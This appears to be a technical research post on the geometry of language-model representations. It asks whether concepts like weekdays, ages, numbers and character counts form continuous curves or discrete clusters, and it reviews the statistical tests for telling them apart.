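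Two units in a later layer are enough to produce such a plateau. Let x be a position between 0 and 1 along a direction, and let the units compute

r = max(0, 10(x − 0.45)) − max(0, 10(x − 0.55))

The result r is 0 until x reaches 0.45, rises to 1 by x = 0.55 and then stays at 1. Anyone who measured only r would see two stable regions and a sharp boundary, although x is continuous.

There is some evidence that plateaus arise this way. The softmax function that turns output scores into probabilities cannot explain the results of Janiak and colleagues, because they measured activations before that step. Attention also contains a softmax, and *Activation Plateaus*, a later post about GPT-2-style models, notes that it could have a similar flattening effect. But the post reports that freezing the attention outputs left the plateaus in place, while freezing the outputs of the small networks that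 follow attention removed them. Those networks contain units much like the two above.

Plateaus can also occur when activations lie on a curve. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that if ordinary activations lie on a manifold, a model may push slightly off-manifold activations back onto it. Small movements away from the curve would then have no effect, while movements along it could still change the output smoothly. A straight path between two activations usually moves both along the curve and away from it, so a plateau on that path doesn't show whether the activations form a curve or a set of clusters. Flat stretches along the curve itself, with a jump between each value and the next, would be much better evidence for separate categories.

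## The case for a continuous curve

Wednesday is more like Thursday than Saturday, and being 30 is more like being 31 than being 60. The case for a curve starts from such similarities. If a model's activations for different values become smoothly less similar as the values get further apart, the centroids lie in order along a path, which usually bends.

The idea comes from cognitive science, where the psychologist Roger Shepard and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors described concepts as spaces in which similar things lie close together. Wurgaft and colleagues draw on this work and mention that people who get the current day of the week wrong usually name a neighbouring day.

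### From similar weekdays to a circle

Suppose the seven weekday centroids all have length 1, and the similarity between two of them (their dot product) depends only on how many days apart they are. As a made-up example, let it be 1 for a day and itself, 0.6 for days one apart, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart, which is the furthest apart two days can be in a cycle of seven. The 49 similarities form a matrix S in which every row contains the same numbers, shifted one place from the row above.

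Principal component analysis then amounts to finding patterns of seven numbers, one per day, that keep their shape when multiplied by S. One such pattern is a wave that goes once round the week, cos(2πj/7), where j numbers the days from 0 to 6. Multiplying by S replaces each day's number with a weighted sum over all the days. The two days at distance d from day j contribute

cos(2π(j+d)/7) + cos(2π(j−d)/7) = 2 cos(2πd/7) cos(2πj/7)

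which is day j's own number times a factor that is the same for every day. The wave therefore keeps its shape, and its total factor is

λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.6)cos(2π/7) + 2(0.3)cos(4π/7) + 2(0.1)cos(6π/7) ≈ 1.43

The sine wave sin(2πj/7) has the same factor. Together the two waves put day j at a position proportional to

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

so the days lie on a circle, about 51 degrees apart. Waves that go round the week two or three times have factors of only 0.32 and 0.25, and the circle accounts for 72% of the variance among the centroids.

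If every pair of different days had a similarity of 0.3 instead, all three factors would be 0.7 and no plane would stand out. The centroids would be the equally spaced corners of a simplex, as in the simplest categorical code. The circle arises because similarity falls as days get further apart. The derivation uses only the seven centroids and makes no assumption about what lies between them.

### From an ordered sequence to an arch

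Ages have two ends and don't form a cycle, but their centroids can still lie on a curve. If five ages have centroids of length 1, and the cosine similarity between two centroids falls by 0.2 with each step in age, the youngest and oldest have a similarity of 0.2. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their similarity, so neighbouring ages are 0.63 apart and the youngest and oldest are 1.26 apart. On a straight line, the four steps would put the youngest and oldest 2.53 apart, so the path through the centroids must bend.

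The first two principal components show how it bends:

| | Youngest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | −0.62 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Component 2 | −0.28 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.28 |

The first component puts the ages in order and accounts for 65% of the variance. The second accounts for 18% and separates the ages in the middle from those at both ends, so a plot of the two shows an arch. The remaining components add smaller, faster oscillations. An arch can also be an artefact of the projection, so an arch alone does not establish a curve.

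Wurgaft and colleagues found open curves for ages and letters of the alphabet in Llama 3.1 8B, and loops for weekdays and months.

### Where the similarities come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these similarities to which words appear near each other in text. They worked out the theory for word embedding models such as word2vec, which are simpler than language models and give each word one fixed vector. These models approximately learn the leading components of a matrix with the entries

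M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)))

where P(i,j) is how often words i and j appear near each other and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. An entry is 0 if two words meet as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they meet twice as often.

In English Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on the time between them and falls off roughly exponentially. The same is true of years. M can therefore take the place of S in the derivation above. Karkada and colleagues proved that months should then form a loop and years an open, rippled arch, and calculated the size of each wave:

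a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

Here k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly the similarity falls off. Higher-frequency waves are smaller, so a two-dimensional plot shows a simple circle or arch, and the ripples appear only when the plot includes a third component.

These shapes matched those formed by word vectors computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and by the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "In the year 1776". Some of the mismatches have obvious causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but in Gemma the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that it means the month. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not explain this effect of context.

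Karkada and colleagues also set all co-occurrences between months to chance level and recomputed the word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The time of year therefore seems to organise much of the vocabulary, not only the month names. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also formed a loop. A calendar loop can therefore represent time much more finely than by month, at least in word vectors.

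The theory also explains why linear probes, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's date probes, can work even when the representation is a curve. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can combine the components of a rippled curve into a good estimate of the year.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry. It recovers the circle of months and explains why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

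### A circle made of on-off features

Text statistics can produce a circle of concepts even when there is nothing between its points. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which words occur in Wikipedia passages. The network had to fit a vocabulary of 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. Each month was either present or absent in a passage, so the input contained no value between January and February. The network's vectors for the twelve months still formed a circle.

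The network arranged the months in a circle because overlapping vectors save space when words tend to occur together. If "December" is present, its overlap with "Christmas" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" too. With more dimensions, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular, as in a categorical code, while the Roman numerals one to ten still had an ordered structure. The same twelve words can therefore form a circle or a set of separate axes, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

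Prieto and colleagues contrast such features with ones that encode a value the network uses in a calculation. They trained another network to name the compass direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so co-occurrence could not produce a map. The network still learned one, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98% normally, 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept, and 22% when only those directions were removed.

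A circle of weekdays in a language model could come from co-occurrence alone, or from the model calculating with positions on the circle. Positions between the days are more likely to mean something if the model calculates with them. If the circle comes only from co-occurrence, it is little evidence about the space between the days. Prieto and colleagues leave distinguishing the two origins in realistic models to future work.

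### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues connect similarity to length along a curve. Let φ(z) be the vector for a value z, scaled to length 1, and let d be the distance between two values, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity is g(d²), where g is smooth and decreasing. A value's similarity to itself is 1, so for small d

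‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

A short step along the curve therefore has a length of about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up short steps gives the same factor for any stretch of the curve, however much it bends. The point halfway along the curve between two values then corresponds to the value halfway between them, which is generally not true of the midpoint of the straight line.

They tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2-small. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were further apart. When they measured each year by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on the logarithmic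 scale as the step from 1900 to 1901. They adopted this scale only after the plain one failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. For the dates of the year, a plain circular scale gave a correlation of 0.97 in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

For dates and colours, the fit worked only after projection onto a few components. The exponential similarities in Wikipedia suggest a possible reason. With an exponential, the squared distance between the representations of two close values is proportional to the difference d between the values, not to d². The path through the representations therefore grows without limit as finer values are added. Keeping only the leading components removes the fastest oscillations and gives the curve a finite length.

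The result also depends on intermediate values, because without them there is no path to measure. Dates have many, but the weekdays are seven separate values, and assuming a continuous path through them would assume that the concept is graded, which is the question in dispute.

### Weekday circles in language models

Engels and colleagues made the best-known case that some concepts need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first, and dog breeds on separate axes are an example of the second. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other. For example, if the horizontal position on a circle of radius 1 is 1, the vertical position must be 0.

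This definition does not require continuity, so seven points at the corners of a heptagon can qualify. Real features rarely fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each one comes. They grouped similar sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by this measure. The cluster for weekdays ranked 9th, twentieth-century years 15th and months 28th.

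To find out whether models use the circles, they asked questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly answer the questions, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the starting day to another day's position on a fitted circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains most of what these models use to identify the starting day.

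Another experiment moved Mistral's activations to a grid of points inside, on and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Some of these points lay between two days, but the experiment recorded only the most likely answer at each point, so seven wedge-shaped categories would produce the same results as a continuous angle.

In ordinary text, Engels and colleagues found no activations between adjacent days on the circle. So they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations onto the weekday plane. The early phrases moved towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, much as in the test with "midnight on Tuesday" that Olah suggested. Mistral can therefore produce activations between the weekday clusters.

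These activations could lie on a continuous curve of time, or they could be mixtures of two neighbouring days. The two possibilities are hard to distinguish in the projection, because the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days is only 10% of the radius inside the circle. Engels and colleagues also did not test whether later layers use the difference between early and late Monday, and their measurements come from layer 30, close to the model's output.

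### The number helix

Numbers have an order, but their digits also repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for a number a from 0 to 99 as a weighted sum of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a single circle is a helix, like a coiled spring, and they call the version with several circles a generalised helix.

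A test of whether GPT-J uses this helix took addition problems and replaced the activation for one of the numbers, a, with the activation for a different number, or with a fitted approximation of it. The test measured how much this raised the score of the answer that would be correct with the new number. At the best layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the real activation, 7.21 with the helix, 6.83 with the circles alone and 6.13 with principal components. It rose by only 3.09 with a polynomial curve, which is smooth but has no repeating pattern.

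This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses a curved representation of numbers, but similarity does not simply fall as numbers get further apart. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 40 and 50 are at the same point and 45 is on the opposite side. The circle with period 2 has only two positions for whole numbers, one for even and one for odd, so it is effectively categorical. The helix combines a graded code for size with nearly categorical information about digits.

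Circles are useful for addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, where later layers build the helix of their sum. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity to do this, but they could not isolate the step. The helix did worse than principal components in three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about numbers. Its usefulness for addition does not rule out the simpler logarithmic scale that researchers found in other models using linear probes.

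### Counting characters

The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence for a continuous code than the weekday circle, because character count has many closely spaced values. Nine whole-number counts lie between 40 and 50, and the model's task requires distinguishing them. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count after layer 1, and the classifiers had a typical error of five characters. The activations for neighbouring counts therefore overlap, leaving no empty gaps to interpret.

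The model needs the character count when text has a fixed line width. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word takes ten characters and only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word, such as "tin", would fit.

The ten features cover overlapping parts of the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. At 50 characters, the relative strengths of these two features place the activation between them. The curve rebuilt from all ten has slight kinks near each feature's direction.

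Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve's shape as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. Putting them on one line would crowd neighbouring counts together or make the activations for high counts very long. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and their activations similar in length. The team got the same kind of rippled curve in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled all the others.

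The bend also makes it possible to compare two counts. An attention head scores pairs of tokens with a dot product, here between the current count i and the line width k. If both lay on a single line, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two match. On a circle, the score is

cos(θᵢ − θₖ)

which is highest when the two angles are equal. Rotating one circle by a small angle moves the peak to where the count is slightly below the width, and the head can then detect that the line is almost full. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside one such head it is close to 1, at a small offset.

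One attention head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so a single head is not enough to distinguish all the values. Other heads have different offsets, and the heads' combined outputs form a curve that does separate them. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from those that do not. On real text, this boundary distinguished places with and without a line break with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

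Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly. In the "aluminum" prompt they subtracted the centroid for the true count and added the centroid for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Changing only the part of the activations within the six-dimensional subspace, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model started a new line. Together with the evidence from the attention heads, this shows that the model uses positions all along the curve. However, the output is a choice between breaking the line and continuing it, so the experiment does not show that a graded position inside the model produces a graded change in what it writes.

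## How centroid projections can test for a curve

Much of the evidence for curves comes from projections of centroids, which anyone with access to a model's activations can compute. These projections can show whether a concept's values are in order and whether the path through them bends. They show much less about the space between the values, because averaging removes the individual activations that might lie there.

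### From prompts to a fitted curve

The first step is to write prompts that differ only in the concept's value. Gupta and Shenk had a language model write sentences such as "The family is eagerly waiting for their child to be born tomorrow", each in ten versions with different endings, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". Every scenario appears once at every time horizon, so the subject and sentence structure affect all ten centroids equally. The wording of the endings is harder to control. "In five years" and "in fifty years" are neighbouring long horizons, but they also share words, so their centroids could be close for either reason. Phrasing each value in several ways, such as "in a year" and "in twelve months", would help separate the two explanations.

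The next step is to run the prompts through the model and record one activation for each, at a fixed layer and token position. Gupta and Shenk use the last token. Averaging the activations for each value k gives its centroid, μ_k.

The next step is to fit a principal component analysis to the activations of all prompts together and project the centroids onto the leading components. Fitting it to the centroids alone is riskier because four centroids always fit exactly into three dimensions, so three components would capture every difference between them, including noise. Components fitted to the pooled activations follow the directions along which individual prompts vary most. These directions may reflect the scenario more than the concept, so it helps to check how much of the variance between centroids remains after the projection. Gupta and Shenk keep three components for plots and ten for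 measurements.

Finally, fit a cubic spline γ through the projected centroids in the concept's order, so that γ(k) = μ_k for every value. To measure its length L, Gupta and Shenk sample 500 points along it and add up the distances between them. The tortuosity is

τ = L / ‖μ_K − μ₁‖

where μ₁ and μ_K are the first and last centroids. The length of the spline between two centroids gives their distance along the curve. The correlation between these distances and the differences between the values is the isometry coefficient, which is 1 if distance along the curve is proportional to difference in value. For a cycle such as the weekdays, the spline has to close into a loop, and tortuosity has no meaning because the loop has no ends.

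Raw distances from different layers are not comparable. In Gupta and Shenk's seven models, average activation length grew 5- to 192-fold from the first layer to the last. Tortuosity is a ratio, so this growth does not affect it.

### How a projection can mislead

A spline has no corners, so it looks smooth even if the centroids are in random positions. Noise in the centroids also makes it longer. Suppose ten centroids lie on a straight line, one step apart, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 steps in each of ten components. The path from centroid to centroid then has a tortuosity of about 1.6, close to the 1.57 of a half circle.

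Isomap, which An and colleagues used to plot historical eras, can place separate clusters on a line even when they don't lie on one. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures the distance along the links between each pair of points, and draws a map that preserves these distances. Suppose three clusters form a triangle, with A and C each at distance 1 from B and 1.3 from each other. If links join A to B and B to C, but not A to C, the only route from A to C has length 2. Isomap will then put the three clusters on a straight line with B in the middle.

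Averaging can create intermediate centroids even when there are no intermediate activations. Suppose a model has only two states for age, young and old, and the old state occurs in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of prompts about people aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The five centroids are then evenly spaced along a straight line, although every activation is at one of its two ends.

### The horseshoe effect

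Ordered data often form an arch in a projection, even when the property behind the order is a straight scale. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the two voted differently, and compressed the large distances because the small ones are more meaningful. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which positions points to match a table of distances as closely as possible. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

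To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues assumed that members are evenly spaced on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. Each bill divides the scale at a random point, and members on opposite sides of it vote differently. The probability that two members disagree therefore equals the distance between them. Multidimensional scaling would recover the straight line if all these distances were known exactly, but it produces a horseshoe when the large distances are compressed.

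Principal components of the raw votes look similar, and a simple case shows why. Take ten centroids and let every step from one to the next have length 1 and be perpendicular to all the other steps. The squared distance between centroids i and j is then |i − j|, and the positions of centroid k on the first two components are proportional to

cos(π(k − ½)/10) and cos(2π(k − ½)/10)

In the full space, the path makes a right-angled turn at every centroid. In the plot, however, the ten points lie exactly on a parabola because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The two components account for 62% and 16% of the variance, so the plot looks like a good summary of a smooth arch.

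Centroids that lie exactly on a straight line have only one principal component. An arch too large for noise to explain is therefore evidence against a straight line, but not evidence for a smooth curve.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", the wave-like components that principal component analysis produces from smooth or shifted signals. They also show three datasets with the same principal components: a single cloud of points, a mixture of clouds, and a dinosaur drawn with one continuous line.

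*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example with only one underlying signal. Researchers often combine neurons from different recording sessions, so each neuron's response has a small time shift τ:

a z(t + τ) ≈ a z(t) + aτ z′(t)

The second term adds a component shaped like the signal's rate of change, even though the neurons carry no additional signal. All the numbers in a language model's activation come from the same computation, so this artefact should not arise there. Still, the example shows that a second component need not represent a second property.

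### Null models and shuffled labels

To help interpret a projection, the table gives the results for four arrangements of four centroids without noise. The percentages are shares of the variance between centroids, and tortuosity is measured along straight segments from each centroid to the next.

| Arrangement | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Tortuosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a line | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
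| Evenly spaced on a half circle | 77% | 23% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Perpendicular steps | 68% | 20% | 12% | 1.73 |
| Equidistant clusters | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 |

Four equidistant clusters, the simplest categorical code, form a tetrahedron. Its three principal components explain equal shares of the variance, and its points have no inherent order. A two-dimensional plot leaves out a third of the variance, and one can still draw a smooth curve through the four points. The clusters also have the highest tortuosity in the table, so high tortuosity may mean there is no ordered path.

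With real data, noise makes the three components unequal. One can estimate how unequal by simulating equidistant clusters many times, with the same number of prompts and the same scatter as the real activations, and repeating the analysis on each simulation. Real categories need not be equally far apart, so rejecting this null model does not rule out every categorical code.

Shuffling can be done in two ways, which test different things. One is to shuffle the values among the prompts before averaging, which should move all the centroids close to the overall average. Any shape that remains is noise. Gupta and Shenk applied this control to the linear probes that define their time direction. The probes distinguished short from long horizons with a peak accuracy of about 99%, but with only about 50% accuracy when trained on shuffled labels. This shows that the activations contain information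 about the time horizon, but not whether that information forms a curve or separate clusters, since either would pass the test.

Shuffling the order of the finished centroids tests whether the path is shorter in the concept's order than in other orders. The test needs enough values because four centroids have only twelve possible orders (counting a path and its reverse as one), so the correct order would give the shortest path by chance about 8% of the time. Ten centroids have more than 1.8 million possible orders.

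### Predicting a missing centroid

A stricter test is to leave out one centroid and predict it from the others. Gurnee and Tegmark tested a date probe in a similar way, by leaving a whole century out of its training data.

Each hypothesis suggests a different prediction. On a straight line with even spacing, the missing centroid is halfway between its two neighbours. On a smooth curve, a cubic through the two nearest centroids on each side should be more accurate:

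μ̂_k = (−μ_{k−2} + 4μ_{k−1} + 4μ_{k+1} − μ_{k+2}) / 6

If the clusters' centroids are equidistant, a centroid's neighbours are no more informative than any other centroid, and the average of all the other centroids is the best of the three predictions. The table gives the errors in predicting the third of seven centroids, without noise, as multiples of the distance between neighbours.

| True arrangement | Average of all others | Midpoint of neighbours | Cubic |
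|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1.34 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Perpendicular steps | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Equidistant clusters | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The cubic is clearly best only for the circle. It is slightly worse than the midpoint for perpendicular steps, which look like a smooth arch in a plot. The test can therefore detect a false arch that looks real in a plot.

For a fair test, the prompts for the missing value must also be left out when fitting the principal components. The cubic prediction is more sensitive to errors in the centroids than the midpoint is, so noise can hide a slight bend. If the values are unevenly spaced, the formulas need different weights, which for time horizons could be based on the logarithm of the number of days.

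The test cannot reveal gaps between the centroids, so seven tight clusters on a circle would also pass.

### Gaps between individual activations

Looking for gaps requires the individual activations. The simplest approach is to project them onto one direction, such as the line through two neighbouring centroids, and check whether their distribution has one peak or two.

Hartigan's dip test compares the cumulative distribution of the activations, which gives the share below each position, with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest difference between the two. It is close to 0 for a large sample with one peak and reaches 0.25 if half the activations are at one point and half at another. In a large sample, even a small irregularity can be statistically significant, so the size of the dip matters as well as the p-value.

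The bimodality coefficient uses only the distribution's skewness s, which measures asymmetry, and its kurtosis κ, which measures how heavy the tails are:

b = (s² + 1) / κ

The coefficient is 1/3 for a normal distribution, 5/9 for a uniform one and 1 for two equal groups at separate points. By convention, a value above 5/9 suggests two peaks. This rule is unreliable in both directions. Two equally large normal clusters form two peaks once their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, but the coefficient does not reach 5/9 until they are about 3.7 apart. An exponential distribution has a coefficient of 5/9 but only one peak. The dip test and the coefficient can therefore disagree, as they did for Gupta and Shenk's time horizons.

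The choice of prompts matters more than the statistic. If the prompts mention only "today" and "in fifty years", two peaks are compatible with any code, because no prompt has a value in between. A test for gaps needs closely spaced values, such as character counts, or several prompts for one value that should be intermediate. In the example with two states for age, the activations for 40-year-olds would have two separate peaks even though their centroid is exactly in the middle.

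Counting connected components is a way to look for gaps in several dimensions at once. The method links every pair of activations closer than a distance ε, counts the separate groups, and repeats this with larger values of ε. Every activation starts as its own group, and eventually they all join. If the count stays at seven over a wide range of ε, the activations probably form seven clusters. The same method can count loops. Gupta and Shenk scaled each activation to length 1 before applying the method and found almost the same number of persistent components for short horizons as for long ones. However, they analysed the two sets separately, so the result does not show whether a gap lies between them.

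This method can also miss gaps when there are many dimensions. Suppose two clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,000 dimensions and their centres are 10 apart. Two activations from the same cluster are typically about 89.4 apart, and two from different clusters about 90.0. The gap is obvious along the line between the centres but has almost no effect on distances in the full space. The activations therefore need to be projected first, and a poorly chosen projection can also hide the gap.

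### Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, specify several possible shapes in advance and measure how well activations fit each one. Each prompt has a numerical label y, such as its position in the year. A shape determines the ideal distance d between any two labels. With labels between 0 and 1, three of the seven shapes are:

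- **Line:** d = |yᵢ − yⱼ|
- **Circle:** d = 2 sin(π min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|))
- **Clusters:** d = 0 if yᵢ = yⱼ, and 1 otherwise

The other four are a half circle, logarithmic versions of the line and the half circle, and a circle with distance measured around the edge instead of straight across.

Multidimensional scaling converts the ideal distances into target positions in three dimensions. A linear regression then finds the matrix W that best maps the activations x onto these positions. Tiblias and colleagues apply W to activations that the regression has not used and calculate the stress:

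S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

The stress S is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if W maps every activation to the same point. The reported score is −log S, so higher is better.

Their prompts describe three people and ask which one meets a condition. For example, three people take a bus on different dates, and the model has to name the one who went first. Some questions use similar contexts but ask about a category, such as who was born in spring. They tested five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the base versions of three of them. For each task, the table shows the shape that fit best in the most models and the range of the eight models' best scores.

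| Task | Values | Most common best shape | Models | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Days of the year | Circle | 7 of 8 | 2.1–3.3 |
| Time of day | Times such as 16:15 | Circle | 7 of 8 | 1.1–1.5 |
| Duration | One day to four years | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 2.7–3.4 |
| Frequency | Daily to every six years | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Historical event | 1900 to 2000 | Half circle | 6 of 8 | 1.1–2.6 |
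| Season | Four seasons | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.0–8.5 |
| Part of the day | Four parts | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.2–8.8 |
| Temperature | Warm or cold month | Clusters | 4 of 8 | 6.0–7.5 |

With the same kind of birthday sentence, the projected centroids at the end of the prompt in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct formed a circle when the question was about the order of dates, and clusters when it was about seasons. So a concept can look graded or categorical depending on the question and on where in the prompt one measures it.

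The method also extends to two-dimensional concepts. For 2,000 prompts about where people live, a sphere fitted the activations of all three tested models better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface.

### How far the shape scores can be trusted

When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels as a control, most scores fell sharply. The season score in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dropped from about 5.5 to 1.0. But for time of day, the same model scored 1.21 with the real labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 1.04 and 0.98. This comparison therefore gives only weak evidence for a circle of hours. Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the time expression but not at the end of the prompt.

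Scores for rival shapes are often close. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.27, the other version of the circle 2.21 and the half circle 2.15. Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times and found a statistically distinct winner for every task except temperature, which makes the ranking reliable even though the differences can be small.

A bigger problem is that a linear map can arrange separate clusters in almost any shape. If the centroids are the corners of a simplex, some matrix W will place them on a line, a half circle or a circle. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge this for two clusters. With only warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes had identical scores, and the circle scored 0 because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it. The problem also occurs with more clusters. For the four seasons, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 6.85 for clusters, 6.55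 for a half circle and 6.31 for a line.

Testing on new prompts does not solve this if the values are the same as in training. Dates are a better case because many of the 365 days will be missing from the training half. Even so, a model could represent only the month of each date. If it placed every date at the middle of its month on a perfect circle, the stress would be about 0.011 and the score about 4.5, which is higher than any model's actual score for dates. The published scores therefore do not show that the models represent positions within a month.

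The test is also biased against the cluster hypothesis when there are many values, because at most four points can be equidistant in three dimensions. This limit partly explains a low cluster score for dates or durations. Evidence for clusters is more convincing, because a linear map cannot turn points on a line into a tetrahedron. But W may discard directions that distinguish dates within a season, so a good cluster score does not show that the model lacks those directions.

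Tiblias and colleagues are cautious about the logarithmic lines for a different reason. The durations and frequencies in their prompts were roughly logarithmically spaced, so the pattern could come from the dataset.

### Do models use the fitted subspace?

Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the first-layer activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of the date or time. Noise in two dimensions found by their method reduced accuracy on three tasks. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least about 100 dimensions. The effect was smallest for parts of the day, probably because the last token of a time such as 19:37 contains the minutes, so the noise left the hour intact.

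This is good evidence that the model uses information in the subspace, but not that its shape matters. Noise would also cause errors if the subspace contained separate clusters.

The rank correlation between how well the shapes fit and how accurately the models answered was 0.51 among the three instruction-tuned Llama models, but −0.03 among the three smaller instruction-tuned models from different families. Gemma-2-2b-it had the best fit score of all eight models for durations, yet it answered only 26% of those questions correctly, which is worse than choosing one of the three people at random. GPT-2 showed a similar mismatch between fit and accuracy for weekdays.

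### What each test can separate

None of the tests in this table shows what a model would write from a position between two values.

| Test | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tortuosity | A straight path from a bent one, if noise is low | A smooth curve from clusters or perpendicular steps |
| Shares of variance | Equidistant clusters from an ordered path | A smooth curve from an ordered path with sharp turns |
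| Shuffled labels | Information about the value from noise | Clusters, lines and curves |
| Shuffled order | Ordered from unordered centroids, if there are enough | A line from a curve |
| Missing centroid | A line, a smooth curve and equidistant clusters | A continuous curve from tight clusters along it |
| Dip test and bimodality coefficient | One peak from two along a chosen direction | A gap in the code from a gap in the prompts |
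| Connected components | Joined from separate groups, after a suitable projection | A gap in the code from a gap in the prompts |
| Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling | Rival shapes, if there are many values | A line or circle from clusters that a linear map can rearrange |
| Noise in a subspace | Information the model uses from information it ignores | Clusters, lines and curves |

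## Historical eras as a curve or as clusters

An and colleagues make the most direct claim that language models represent historical time as a continuous curve and not as separate clusters. Their Time Travel Engine steers a model towards the language and beliefs of a past era, using either one fixed vector per era or a curve fitted through the eras. However, the curve clearly helped only one of their four models, and they published no results for a period between two eras.

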